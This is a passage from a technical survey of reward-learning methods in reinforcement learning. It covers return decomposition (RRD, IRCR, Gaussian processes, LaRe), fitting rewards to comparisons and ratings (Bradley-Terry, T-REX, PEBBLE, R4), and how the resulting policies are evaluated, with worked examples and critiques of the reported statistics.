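2. Draw a few stored episodes at random. From each, draw K different steps out of T, the episode's length.
3. Add up the reward model's predictions for those K steps and multiply by T/K to estimate the total.
4. Adjust the reward model to reduce the squared difference between y and this estimate.
5. Train the policy on the model's step rewards, then return to the first step.

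The estimate is right on average, but it varies with the steps drawn. The expected square of an error equals the square of its average plus its variance, so sampling adds a term to the loss. Ren and colleagues prove that

RRD loss = full squared-error loss + average over episodes of T² · Var(r̂) · (1/K) · (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1)),

where Var(r̂) is the variance of the predicted rewards within an episode. The extra term is a penalty on uneven rewards. It shrinks as K grows and vanishes at K = T, where RRD becomes the ordinary least-squares fit. At K = 1, for episodes of equal length, the best solution is IRCR's average score divided by T. K therefore moves the method between the two.

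Suppose a four-step episode has a score of 4. Predicted rewards of (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both sum to 4, so the full loss is zero for each. The even rewards have no variance, so their penalty is zero. The uneven rewards have a mean of 1 and a variance of (9 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3, so T² · Var = 48. Their penalty is 48 at K = 1, 16 at K = 2 and 0 at K = 4.

When K = 2, half of the possible pairs include the first step and give an estimate of 2 × 4 = 8, while the other half give 0. Both estimates differ from the true score by 4, so the squared error is always 16.

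### What the preference for even rewards gains and loses

When many reward functions fit the scores, the penalty favours the smoothest. This suits running tasks, where the robot earns a similar amount on most steps. With T = 1,000 and K = 64, the penalty is about 14,600 times the variance of the per-step rewards. If a robot earns an average of 5 per step with a standard deviation of 1, sampling error changes the estimated total by about 121 points, which is 2.4% of a return of 5,000, so the correct reward incurs only a small penalty. Smooth rewards also make the reward model's updates less noisy, which Ren and colleagues give as a second reason for the benefit.

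When a single step earns the whole score G, the same penalty can give the correct reward function a higher loss than one that predicts zero for every step. The penalty on the correct rewards is G²(T − K)/K, which is 14.6 G² at T = 1,000 and K = 64, while predicting zero throughout gives a loss of only G².

With more episodes, the fit becomes a compromise. Suppose half of the episodes contain one special step X, worth 4, and three ordinary steps worth 0, while the other half contain four ordinary steps. Minimising the RRD loss gives these rewards:

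| K | Penalty on the correct rewards, in an episode with X | Fitted reward for X | Fitted reward for an ordinary step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 2.60 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

X still gets the most reward at every K, so an agent with a fixed number of steps would still seek X. But ordinary steps now get positive reward they haven't earned. If the agent could make an episode longer by avoiding X, it could get more reward by doing so when K is small. At K = 1, ten ordinary steps would get 4.3 in total, more than an episode that contains X and then ends.

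Ren and colleagues also derived a version without the penalty. It estimates the variance from the same K steps and subtracts the penalty from the loss, so it targets the full squared error, but its updates are noisier. This version is the natural one to try when a few events probably decide the score.

### RRD on the running tasks

Ren and colleagues tested RRD on OpenAI Gym's MuJoCo tasks with a limit of 1,000 steps. They replaced the step rewards with zeros and gave the sum of the original rewards at the end of each episode. They used a small neural network as the reward model and trained the policy with soft actor-critic. Each update of the reward model used 64 steps from each of four episodes. They ran every method 30 times with different random starting points, far more runs than most studies in this area use, and measured the true return of the policies. A high true return shows that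 the learned reward was good enough to train that policy, but not that the reward was correct.

RRD generally learned faster than IRCR and RUDDER and reached better final policies. According to Ren and colleagues, RUDDER did worse because predicting a score far in advance is difficult and because it needs fresh data from the current policy, whereas RRD can reuse old episodes. They say IRCR did worse because it splits the score evenly across an episode, which cannot show when the reward arose. IRCR's original soft actor-critic settings differed from theirs, so they also ran IRCR with their own settings. That helped in some tasks, but IRCR still did not match RRD overall.

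The version of RRD without the penalty did worse than the standard version in most tasks, so preferring even rewards helped there. Because the true rewards in these tasks change gradually, the result is weak evidence about tasks in which a few steps determine the outcome.

The team also compared the predicted reward with the distance the robot moved forward in the same step, using 1,000 samples from the first million training steps. The two were highly correlated, which is more direct evidence that RRD had found the main part of the true reward than a policy's score would be.

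Ren and colleagues also varied K from 1 to 128 while keeping 256 steps in each batch. Larger values generally did better, but the improvement was marginal in most tasks and clear only in HalfCheetah. They point out that HalfCheetah episodes never end early, so they are the longest on average. The penalty formula supports this explanation. If a Hopper falls after 100 steps, a sample of 64 covers most of the episode, and the penalty is about 57 times the variance, compared with 14,600 times for a full-length episode. The fixed batch size complicates the comparison between values of K, because a batch with K = 128 contains steps from only two episodes, while one with K = 1 can draw on 256.

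K has little effect in the other tasks, even though training a reward model with K = 1 pushes it toward a uniform split of the episode score. If such a model trains almost as good a policy as a more precise one, the policy's score on that task is a poor measure of how precisely a method assigns credit.

Results on Atari games were less uniform. With five runs per game and K = 32, RRD beat every baseline on three of the four games, but IRCR did best on RoadRunner. Ren and colleagues suggest that IRCR had an advantage because it has no reward model that must learn to interpret images. A game of Pong can exceed 20,000 steps, and a full least-squares fit on episodes that long is computationally demanding.

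### Choosing among the basic methods

The choice depends mainly on where in the episode the score arises and whether the agent can collect more data.

| Method | Reward for a step | Good first choice when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full least squares | its fitted share of the total | episodes are short enough to process whole | many different rewards fit a small dataset |
| RUDDER | change in the predicted score | an early event decides a much later result | prediction errors become false rewards |
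| IRCR | average score of episodes containing it | a quick baseline is needed and the agent can explore | steps get credit for what usually accompanies them |
| RRD | its fitted share, pulled towards the episode's average | episodes are long and reward arrives steadily | rare, decisive steps get too little credit |

Training RRD with two or three values of K is an easy check. If the reward for a suspected key event rises sharply with K, as it does for X in the example, the penalty is probably causing RRD to underestimate that event's value. IRCR is worth including in any comparison because it takes so little compute, and a more complex method that cannot beat it has shown no benefit from dividing credit more finely.

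### Gaussian processes and other later methods

Later work keeps the additive score but divides it differently. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Diaster, which cuts each trajectory into two parts, assigns each part a share of the score, and defines a step's reward as an expected difference between such shares. Like RUDDER, Diaster uses differences.

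Xiao and Jiao (2025), in *Likelihood Reward Redistribution*, replaced the single predicted reward for each step with a probability distribution and fitted it by making the observed score as likely as possible. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation*, then linked the steps to one another. A Gaussian process treats the unknown reward as a random function whose values at similar inputs are correlated. A formula called a kernel sets the strength of the correlation. In their main version it is

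k = σ² exp(−d² / 2ℓ²),

where σ² is the variance of the reward, d is the distance between two state-action pairs, and ℓ is the length scale. Two steps at a distance of ℓ have a correlation of 0.61, and two at a distance of 3ℓ have almost none.

To fit the process, the method sets each step's target to the episode's score minus the predicted rewards of the other steps. It then adjusts the predictions, the kernel and an estimate of the noise to make these targets as likely as possible. The policy trains on the average predicted reward. Xiao and Yu show that the ordinary squared-error fit is a special case in which the steps are uncorrelated and the targets have no noise.

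Every step in an episode has the same error, because the target for a step minus its prediction always equals the score minus the predicted total. The kernel changes how strongly that error adjusts each prediction. This is a simpler description of the benefit than theirs, which is that the kernel pools the errors of related steps. Suppose three steps of a four-step episode are nearly identical, the fourth is very different, and there is little noise. Each of the three similar steps then gets about a third of the adjustment that the fourth gets. Under squared error, all four would get the same adjustment, so the repeated situation would get most of the correction simply because it occurred three times.

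Xiao and Yu tested the method on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Swimmer and Walker2d, with the reward given only at the end of each episode and five runs per task. It beat IRCR, RRD with K = 64, and soft actor-critic trained directly on the delayed score. The largest gain was in HalfCheetah. They left out other MuJoCo tasks because not all of them suit a model of correlated steps, so the results show how the method performs under favourable conditions rather than on a typical task.

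The method also needs tuning. The kernel above worked best in three tasks but worst in Walker2d, where two kernels that allow sharper changes did better. HalfCheetah did best with a large initial length scale and Walker2d with a medium one. In a benchmark, researchers can pick the best setting using the true return, but someone with only episode scores has to use extra episodes to choose. Computation also grows with the cube of the episode's length, so doubling the length multiplies the computation by eight.

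### Features written by a language model

The methods so far must learn from the scores alone which parts of the state matter. *Latent Reward* (Qu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to make a first guess at which parts matter. Its method, LaRe, gives GPT-4o a description of the task and the meaning of each number in the state. The model writes several versions of a program that turns a state and action into a few measures of performance, such as height, stability or safe control, then combines them into a better one. LaRe runs the program on random states and returns any error messages to the model until the code works. A small neural network then learns to turn the measures into a reward, using the usual squared error on episode totals.

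As a result, the reward model has far fewer inputs. For HalfCheetah, the programs reduced 17 state variables to about five measures, and the average correlation between an input and the true reward rose from 0.22 to 0.53. For HumanoidStandup, in which a humanoid robot has to get up and keep its balance, they reduced 376 variables to about six, and the correlation rose from 0.20 to 0.49. Without the code check, only 40% of the programs for these two tasks ran.

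On four MuJoCo tasks with five runs each, LaRe beat full least squares, IRCR, RRD and Diaster. It also matched or exceeded policies trained on the true reward at every step. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the language model adding measures that the true reward lacks, such as stability in HumanoidStandup.

The reward formulas for these tasks are public, so GPT-4o may have learned them in training. That would make standard benchmarks easier for LaRe than a new task with only a written description. Qu and colleagues also tested LaRe on a task they designed themselves, which guards better against this problem. The method needs states whose numbers have known meanings, and they leave image-based tasks to future work.

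These studies don't establish a single best method. Ren and colleagues called IRCR the state of the art before RRD, but it performed poorly in experiments by Qu and colleagues, who trained the policy with a different algorithm, TD3. A ranking from one study may therefore depend on the training algorithm and the choice of tasks as much as on how the method divides the score. The comparisons are also incomplete, since Xiao and Yu did not compare their method with LaRe or Diaster.

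Researchers have also applied return decomposition to language models that reason step by step. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) adapts RUDDER by rewarding each segment of the reasoning according to how much it raises the model's probability of producing a reference answer and solution. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest was 90.8%, compared with 85.0% for a standard method that spreads the reward evenly. On the 2025 contest, its accuracy was slightly lower than the standard method's, at 58.3% compared with 60.0%, and training took 1.5 to 2 times as much computation.

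## Fitting a reward to ratings and comparisons

Return decomposition requires a numerical score to match, which comparisons and grades such as "good" don't provide. Most methods for these labels therefore assume a rule for how the labeller turns returns into judgements, then look for the rewards that make the recorded judgements most likely.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

Let Ĝ₁ and Ĝ₂ be the predicted returns of two segments. The Bradley-Terry model gives each segment a weight equal to the exponential of its return. The chance that the labeller prefers the first segment is its share of the total weight:

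P = exp(Ĝ₁) / [exp(Ĝ₁) + exp(Ĝ₂)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(Ĝ₁ − Ĝ₂))]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(Ĝ₁) gives the second form, which depends only on the difference between the returns. If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole set is the product of the individual probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns it into a loss to minimise:

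L = −Σ [μ log P + (1 − μ) log(1 − P)]

Here μ is 1 if the labeller preferred the first segment, 0 if the second, and ½ for a tie.

If the predicted returns are 3 and 1, the difference is 2 and P = 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. The loss is −log 0.88 = 0.13 if the labeller preferred the first segment and −log 0.12 = 2.13 if the labeller preferred the second. Compared with a prediction of P = 0.5, which has a loss of 0.69, a confident wrong prediction raises the loss much more than a confident right one lowers it.

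The slope of the loss with respect to the difference in returns is P − μ. In the example, a label that agrees with the prediction gives a slope of magnitude 0.12, and training widens the difference. A label that disagrees gives a slope of magnitude 0.88, and training narrows it. Without discounting, the slope is the same for the predicted reward of every step in a segment, whichever step the labeller had in mind. The reward model can separate good steps from bad ones only because they appear in different combinations in other segments.

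If no label contradicts the model, scaling up the rewards always improves the fit. Doubling every reward in the example changes the returns to 6 and 2, raises P to 0.98 and lowers the loss to 0.02. With such labels, the rewards stay finite only if training penalizes large network weights or stops early.

### Comparisons gathered during training

The system that Christiano and colleagues built in 2017 ran three processes at once:

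1. The policy acts in the simulator and trains on rewards from the current reward model.
2. The system picks pairs of segments from the policy's trajectories and sends them to the labeller.
3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far, and the updated version goes back to the first process.

On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy at the start. The labeling rate then fell gradually and had halved by two million steps. This schedule gave the policy a usable reward early and left some labels for the new situations it reached later.

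The reward model was an ensemble of three networks, each fitted to its own random resample of the comparisons. The team put the networks' outputs on a common scale and averaged them. To select pairs for comparison, the system drew ten times as many candidates as it needed and kept those on which the three networks' predictions differed most. Disagreement was a crude guide to which comparisons would be informative, and on some tasks this method did worse than picking pairs at random.

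Christiano and colleagues modified the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that the labeller answers at random on 10% of questions, which replaces P with 0.9P + 0.05. The plain model assigns almost no probability to a mistake when the gap in returns is large, but people make mistakes at a roughly constant rate. If the predicted gap is 10 and the labeller presses the wrong key, the modification reduces the loss from about 10 to about 3.

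They also shifted the rewards to an average of zero, since comparisons don't determine a constant added to every reward. This arbitrary choice was harmless because they had made all episodes the same length.

As described earlier, training on a reward learned from simulated labels nearly matched training on the true reward with 700 comparisons and did slightly better with 1,400. Those results are averages of five runs. Training on the learned reward was less stable than training on the true one. Each result with human labels came from a single run, so the differences between human and simulated labels on individual tasks are uncertain.

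The learned reward had a slight lead even though the labels came from the true reward. One reason could be that the equal push on every step might make the learned reward also favour behaviour that comes just before high reward. If a robot crouches and then leaps forward, the labeller prefers the clip for the leap, but the crouch gets credit too. An agent that has not yet managed the leap then earns some reward for crouching. The video game Enduro was a clearer case, with human labels. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so it learned little from the game's own score. The labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their choices did better.

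Atari games needed more labels. With 3,300 simulated comparisons, the method matched or came close to ordinary training on BeamRider and Pong, but never on Breakout or Space Invaders. On most games, human labels worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels.

### T-REX: learning from a ranking of poor attempts

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) kept the Bradley-Terry loss but used no labels during policy training. Its method, T-REX, fits a reward once to a small set of recorded attempts ranked from worst to best, then trains a policy on that reward. Twelve attempts form 66 pairs, so a person could rank them with at most 66 comparisons.

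So few trajectories would not normally be enough to train a neural network, which is why T-REX cuts them into short pieces. For the robot tasks, Brown and colleagues drew 5,000 random pairs of 50-step pieces and labelled the piece from the higher-ranked trajectory as the better one. Some of these labels are wrong, because a good run can contain a bad stretch, but pieces of better runs are better on average.

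The aim was to do better than the best attempt in the set. Imitation methods usually can't, because they look for a policy or reward that makes the recorded behaviour appear nearly optimal. A ranking shows a direction of improvement that the learned reward can extend. Brown and colleagues tested this on attempts from early in a PPO agent's training, and measured how far the final policies travelled:

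| Robot | Attempts used | Best attempt | T-REX | PPO on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah | worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 199.1 |
| Hopper | worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper | worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 15.9 |
| Ant | worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 182.2 |
| Ant | worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 182.2 |

T-REX beat the best attempt in every row except the last. Its results were more mixed when compared with the true reward. Hopper came within about 5% of the best achievable distance, even though T-REX had seen only attempts in which it barely moved. HalfCheetah reached between a quarter and three quarters of that distance, and Ant hardly walked. For Ant, the learned reward's predicted returns also correlated less closely with the true returns.

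Brown and colleagues trained the robot policies on the learned reward plus Gym's penalty on large torques, which is part of the true reward. The reward they tested was therefore partly hand-written. They checked that the penalty alone does not make a robot move forward, so the incentive to run must have come from the ranking.

T-REX still worked with a fair amount of error in the ranking. On Hopper, it performed well until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. Ranking the attempts by when the PPO agent had produced them, on the assumption that later ones were better, gave similar results on most sets of attempts. The researchers also paid people online to compare videos of Atari play. Depending on the game, the majority vote agreed with the true score on 59% to 88% of pairs, and T-REX still beat the best recorded attempt in five of eight games.

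### PEBBLE: reusing old experience

On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues trained the policy with an on-policy algorithm, which learns from fresh trajectories and then discards them. This makes training less sensitive to changes in the learned reward, but it requires a lot of experience. Off-policy algorithms such as soft actor-critic store past steps in a replay buffer and train on them many times. If the reward model is still being updated, the stored rewards soon go out of date. A step stored with a reward of 0.2 might receive 0.8 from the latest model, and an agent that trains on both old and new values learns from a mixture of reward functions.

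*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) addresses this problem by recomputing the reward of every stored step each time the reward model changes. This takes some computation but no new labels or simulator steps.

PEBBLE also begins training with 10,000 steps in which the agent ignores the task and earns a reward for novelty, measured as the logarithm of the distance between its current state and the k-th nearest state it has visited. The first clips that the labeller compares therefore show a wider range of behaviour. Without this phase, they would show an untrained policy twitching and falling, and a labeller can learn little from comparing two such clips.

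Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on DeepMind's Cheetah, Walker and Quadruped, with ten runs per task and a simulated labeller. With 1,400 comparisons, it matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. Even with 2,100 comparisons, their updated version of the 2017 method, which used PPO, did not match PPO trained on the true reward. On Quadruped, relabelling the stored steps greatly improved performance, and the novelty phase improved it further.

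PEBBLE trained Hopper to backflip using 50 human comparisons, while the 2017 work used 900. In both cases the labellers were members of the research team, who knew what feedback the system needed.

### Ranked lists and Elo scores

Labellers normally compare separate pairs of segments, so the data rarely show how one segment relates to many others. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) presents LiRE, a method that uses the same kind of comparison to build a ranked list. LiRE places each new segment by binary search. The labeller compares it with the middle segment of the list, then with the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on until its position is determined.

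Ranking 100 segments this way takes at most 573 comparisons and produces 4,950 ordered pairs. The same number of separate comparisons would produce only 573 pairs but could cover 1,146 segments. LiRE therefore provides more information about each segment but less variety, and Choi and colleagues suggest building several shorter lists to recover some of that variety. The method also assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. One mistake early in a search can put a segment in the wrong part of the list and make many of the derived pairs wrong, although LiRE performed well in tests with simulated mistakes and with human labellers.

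*ELO-Rated Sequence Rewards* (Ju, Hei and colleagues, 2024) converts comparisons into numbers with the Elo system used to rank chess players. A trajectory gains points when it wins a comparison, and more if the win was unexpected. The method spreads the change in rating evenly over the trajectory's steps, which connects comparisons to return decomposition. The evidence so far comes from four Atari games.

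### Ratings as classes

A comparison between two clips cannot show that both are bad. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) instead show the labeller one clip at a time and ask for a grade from 0 to n − 1. They treat the grades as classes and compute the loss from the probability that the reward model gives each one.

The method first rescales the predicted returns so that the lowest in the dataset is 0 and the highest is 1. Call the rescaled return G̃. Boundaries B₀ = 0, B₁, …, Bₙ = 1 divide this range into n classes, and the probability of grade i is

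Q(i) = exp[−k(G̃ − Bᵢ)(G̃ − Bᵢ₊₁)] / (the sum of the same expression over all classes).

The product in the exponent is negative only when G̃ lies between the two boundaries, so the class that contains the return gets the highest probability. The constant k sets how sharply a class's probability falls as G̃ moves outside its boundaries. The loss is −log Q(c) for the grade c the labeller gave, summed over all clips.

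Suppose the grades are "bad", "neutral" and "good", with boundaries at 0.3 and 0.7, and k = 10. For a clip with a rescaled return of 0.8, the exponents for the three grades, in order, are −4, −0.5 and 0.2, which give probabilities of 0.01, 0.33 and 0.66. If the labeller called the clip good, the loss is 0.41. With k = 30, the probability of "good" rises to 0.89.

The method infers the boundaries between grades from the proportion of clips that received each grade. If a labeller called three of ten clips bad, five neutral and two good, the method sorts the clips by predicted return, from lowest to highest, and puts the boundaries between the third and fourth clips and between the eighth and ninth. The boundaries therefore differ between strict and generous labellers.

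White and colleagues compared the method with PEBBLE-style comparisons, using a simulated labeller and ten runs per task. On Walker, ratings with five or six grades worked better than comparisons. On Quadruped, ratings with two or three grades also worked better, but adding more grades made the results worse, perhaps because the simulated labeller's evenly spaced thresholds were a poor fit for the task. When one of the researchers rated HalfCheetah clips, three to seven grades worked better than two or eight. The best number of grades depends on the task, and Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, confirm that the method has many settings and can be sensitive to them.

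The same team also recruited 20 people with no experience of the tasks. Each spent 30 minutes giving good-or-bad ratings and 30 minutes giving comparisons, in random order. They averaged 14.0 ratings or 8.7 comparisons per minute, and said comparing was more demanding and more discouraging. On HalfCheetah and Swimmer, policies trained on ratings performed about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. Ratings consistently did better among the three most successful participants on each task, but this is weak evidence because those participants were picked by their results.

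White and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. People may grade differently as they tire. Some grades may be rare, which unbalances the data. The loss is also not designed to separate clips with the same grade, so the learned reward may be coarser than one fitted to comparisons.

### R4: matching ranks to ratings

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) write in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* that the loss pulls every return in a grade towards the middle of that grade. This is roughly true of the middle grades, but the formula pushes the returns of clips with the top and bottom grades towards the ends of the scale. If the labeller's real reward gives two "neutral" clips different returns, the loss can therefore penalise a model that predicts both correctly.

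Kharyal and colleagues' method, R4, drops the class boundaries and uses only the order of the grades:

1. Draw one trajectory at random from each grade.
2. Add up the reward model's discounted rewards for each trajectory.
3. Rank the trajectories by these predicted returns, from 0 for the lowest to n − 1 for the highest.
4. Take the average squared difference between the ranks and the grades as the loss, and adjust the reward model to reduce it.

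Suppose three trajectories have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, and the predicted returns rank them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is

[(0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²] / 3 = 0.67.

The model ranks the best trajectory correctly but reverses the other two. Correcting their order brings the loss to zero, whatever the gaps between the returns.

Ordinary ranks cannot be used to train a neural network because a small change in a return usually leaves every rank the same, which gives no direction for improvement. R4 uses a differentiable sort, which produces soft ranks that change smoothly with the returns. For returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, the ordinary ranks are 1, 0 and 2, and one set of soft ranks is 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5. A smoothing setting controls how close the soft ranks are to the ordinary ones. Each update repeats the draw 64 times to make the loss less erratic.

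### What the R4 theorem guarantees

Kharyal and colleagues prove that R4's loss is complete and minimal under three assumptions: the labeller grades trajectories without mistakes by their returns under a fixed reward function, the reward model can represent that function, and the sort produces exact ranks.

R4's loss is complete and minimal with respect to the set of reward functions that give every higher-graded trajectory a higher return than every lower-graded one. Complete means that the loss is at its minimum for every function in this set, so it never rules out the labeller's real reward. Minimal means that the loss is at its minimum for no other functions. The older rating loss is not complete, because it favours particular positions for the returns and can rule out the real reward if its returns lie elsewhere.

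A second theorem allows the soft ranks to be off by ε, provided that ε is less than (√(2n) − 2)/(n − 2). This limit is 0.45 for three grades and 0.31 for ten. The soft ranks in the illustration above are off by up to 0.7, so the theorem would apply only with a sharper sort.

The theorem does not imply that ratings determine the reward. In the earlier task with states A and B, suppose a labeller grades AA as 2, AB as 1 and BB as 0. Any reward with r(A) greater than r(B) puts the three in the right order, and R4 provides no basis for choosing among such rewards. A loss that counted wrongly ordered pairs from different grades would have the same set of solutions as R4's squared differences between ranks, though it would be harder to minimise. The theorem is therefore a good reason to use the order of ratings instead of class boundaries, but a weaker reason to choose R4 over other methods that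 use that order.

The noise-free assumption matters because real labellers make mistakes. For noisy ratings, Kharyal and colleagues show that the expected loss equals the squared distance between a trajectory's rank and its average rating, plus a term that the model cannot change. The model should therefore still learn the right order if better trajectories get higher ratings on average. Their analysis omits the effect of wrong ratings on which trajectories R4 samples together. In a test on a balancing task, they moved some ratings up or down by one level. R4 with 80% of its ratings altered did about as well as the older method with 10% altered.

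### R4 with simulated labels

In their first experiments, Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with the older rating loss and kept everything else the same. They trained soft actor-critic on the true reward for three Gym tasks, saved its trajectories, and graded them by their true returns, with equal numbers in each grade. They then fitted one reward model with each loss and trained new policies on each model, with five runs per method.

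| Task | Final true return, R4 | Final true return, rating-based RL | p-value, final return | p-value, learning speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −19.9 | −39.1 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 9,212 | 8,486 | 0.31 | 0.002 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,638 | 1,746 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Learning speed here is the area under the learning curve. R4 had the higher average on both measures in every task, and in each task one of the two differences was statistically significant at the 5% level. The balanced grades and the competent trajectories made the job easier than it would be in a new task.

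In the second set of experiments, the labels arrived while the policy trained, on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. The baselines were rating-based RL and three methods that learn from comparisons: PEBBLE; SURF, which adds data augmentation; and QPA, which draws its comparisons from the policy's most recent behaviour. The table gives the average true return at the end of training.

| Task | R4 | Rating-based RL | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
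|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 737 | 77 | 246 | 367 | 627 |
| Walker, stand | 594 | 239 | 154 | 293 | 215 |
| Cheetah, run | 748 | 111 | 464 | 496 | 502 |
| Quadruped, walk | 501 | 438 | 107 | 142 | 59 |
| Quadruped, run | 451 | 467 | 215 | 120 | 63 |
| Humanoid, stand | 537 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

Kharyal and colleagues report that R4 learned significantly faster than all four baselines on three tasks and reached a significantly higher final return on four. They used a threshold of p < 0.0125 to account for the four comparisons per task. Their detailed results support the claim about learning speed less well. Measured by area under the learning curve, R4 is significantly better than all four baselines only on Humanoid. On Cheetah, the difference from PEBBLE does not meet the threshold (p = 0.027), and on Quadruped running, R4 does not differ significantly from rating-based RL.

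The count of four for final return does match the reported p-values, but those values appear to come from a test on 50 measurements per method, even though each method had only five runs. Measurements from the same run tend to rise and fall together, so such a test overstates the evidence. This matters most for walking, where R4's lead over QPA is small. Its leads on Humanoid, Cheetah and standing are much larger.

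Besides its loss, R4 differed from the baselines in how it chose clips and in asking for more labels early in training. Giving the baselines the same schedule did not help them, and R4 did about as well without these features on two of the three tasks where the team removed them. The simulated labeller's grades may have mattered more. For the first 40 labels, the labeller used up to 17 grades, with most of the thresholds at low returns, where an untrained agent's behaviour falls. A rating on such a scale can carry about four bits of information, while a choice between two clips carries at most one. A person might struggle to tell so many grades of poor behaviour apart, but R4 kept its advantage over rating-based RL in a small study with human ratings.

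All methods had the same number of labels, but a comparison involves two clips, so someone labelling for PEBBLE, SURF or QPA would have to view twice as many trajectories as someone rating for R4. Equal label counts therefore understate the human effort that comparisons take. The fine grades also give each rating more information. A fairer test would allow the same labelling time for each method and use a rating scale that people can apply.

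The method with the better policy did not always learn the more accurate reward. On Cheetah, R4's policy earned far more reward than PEBBLE's, but PEBBLE's learned reward ranked trajectories more like the true reward did, as measured by the trajectory alignment coefficient.

### Grades for whole episodes

Both rating methods assume that a grade reflects a sum of step rewards. Elahi and colleagues drop that assumption. They describe each trajectory by a list of known features, φ(τ), which can record the order of events. Each of the K grades has its own unknown weights wᵢ, and the probability of grade i is

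P(i) = exp(wᵢ · φ(τ)) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · φ(τ)).

A trajectory's reward is its expected grade. If the three products wᵢ · φ(τ) are 0, 1 and 2, the probabilities of grades 0, 1 and 2 are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and the reward is 1.58. The reward need not be a sum over steps.

After each episode, the algorithm finds the weights that make the past grades most likely. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to the estimated rewards and picks the policy with the highest total. The regret bound resembles the earlier one for success labels, with a factor of e^(8B), where B limits the size of the weights. This factor is about 3,000 for B = 1 and 9 million for B = 2. In their grid-world experiments, Elahi and colleagues used a smaller bonus than the theory requires.

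The approach needs someone to supply the right features, and the proof assumes that the agent already knows how its actions change the state. To keep the computation manageable, the team searched only for policies that depend on the current state alone, so the search can miss the best policy. The formula also treats the grades as separate categories, so the fact that a 2 is usually closer to a 1 than to a 0 has to be learned from data.

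### Choosing between scores, ratings and comparisons

Scores suit tasks in which something, such as a simulator or sensor, measures the outcome, but even exact scores can be hard to fit. Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model with a squared error on the true total reward of each robot clip, and it did much worse than with comparisons, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, where they reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither scores nor comparisons were consistently better. Return decomposition methods such as RRD do learn from totals on similar robot tasks, so the problem is partly how the model uses the scores.

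For human judges, the choice between ratings and comparisons is mostly between speed and precision. At the rates White and colleagues measured, a person can give about 420 ratings or 260 comparisons in half an hour. Ratings work well at the start, when the agent's behaviour varies widely and a person can sort clips into a few groups at a glance. Three to seven grades is a reasonable number to try first. Later, when most clips are competent and would get the same grade, comparisons can still separate them. White and colleagues suggest this combination for future work but did not test it.

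Comparisons are also safer than ratings when several people label the clips or when standards may drift, because a strict judge and a lenient one can agree on which of two clips is better. If the clips come from a fixed dataset and the labeller is consistent, a ranked list gives more information per answer.

Training mostly discards the absolute judgement a person makes by rating a clip "bad". R4 keeps only the order of the grades, and rating-based RL rescales all returns to run from 0 to 1. For clips of equal length, adding a constant to every step's reward leaves both losses unchanged, as it does the Bradley-Terry loss. In a task that ends when the robot falls, the designer therefore still has to decide whether an ordinary step should earn a positive or negative reward.

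## Scoring the trained policy and retraining from scratch

A low loss on held-out labels means that a reward model predicts judgements well, but it doesn't show what an agent will do when it maximises the model's rewards. Researchers therefore usually also train a policy on the learned reward and measure the policy's true return. Most of the comparisons between methods described so far use this test.

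### Running the test

*PrefMoE* (2026), which fits rewards to human comparisons, uses typical settings for a fixed dataset. It trains the policy on the learned rewards with implicit Q-learning, a standard offline algorithm. On running tasks, it averages the policy's score over ten episodes after every 5,000 updates, which gives a learning curve. It repeats the whole procedure with five random seeds and reports the mean and standard deviation.

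A random seed sets the networks' starting weights and the chance events in the simulator. Changing only the policy's seed shows how reliably one reward model trains a policy. Kharyal and colleagues also changed the reward model's seed, which shows how reliably the method produces a useful reward, normally the claim being tested.

For a fair comparison, the baseline policy trained on the true reward needs the same algorithm and number of steps. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, put returns on a common scale with a normalised score:

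score = (J − J_ref) / (J_true − J_ref)

J is the average true return of the policy under test, J_true is that of the policy trained on the true reward, and J_ref is that of a simple reference policy. A score of 0 means the tested policy does as well as the reference policy, and a score of 1 means it does as well as the policy trained on the true reward.

A policy's score depends on which reference counts as zero. Suppose a Hopper policy earns 2,000 and the true-reward baseline earns 3,800. The plain ratio is 53%, but the score is 36% if the reference is standing still, which earns about 1,000. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues clip their scores to between −1 and 1 to make the plots readable. They show the raw returns separately because clipping gives all very bad policies the same score.

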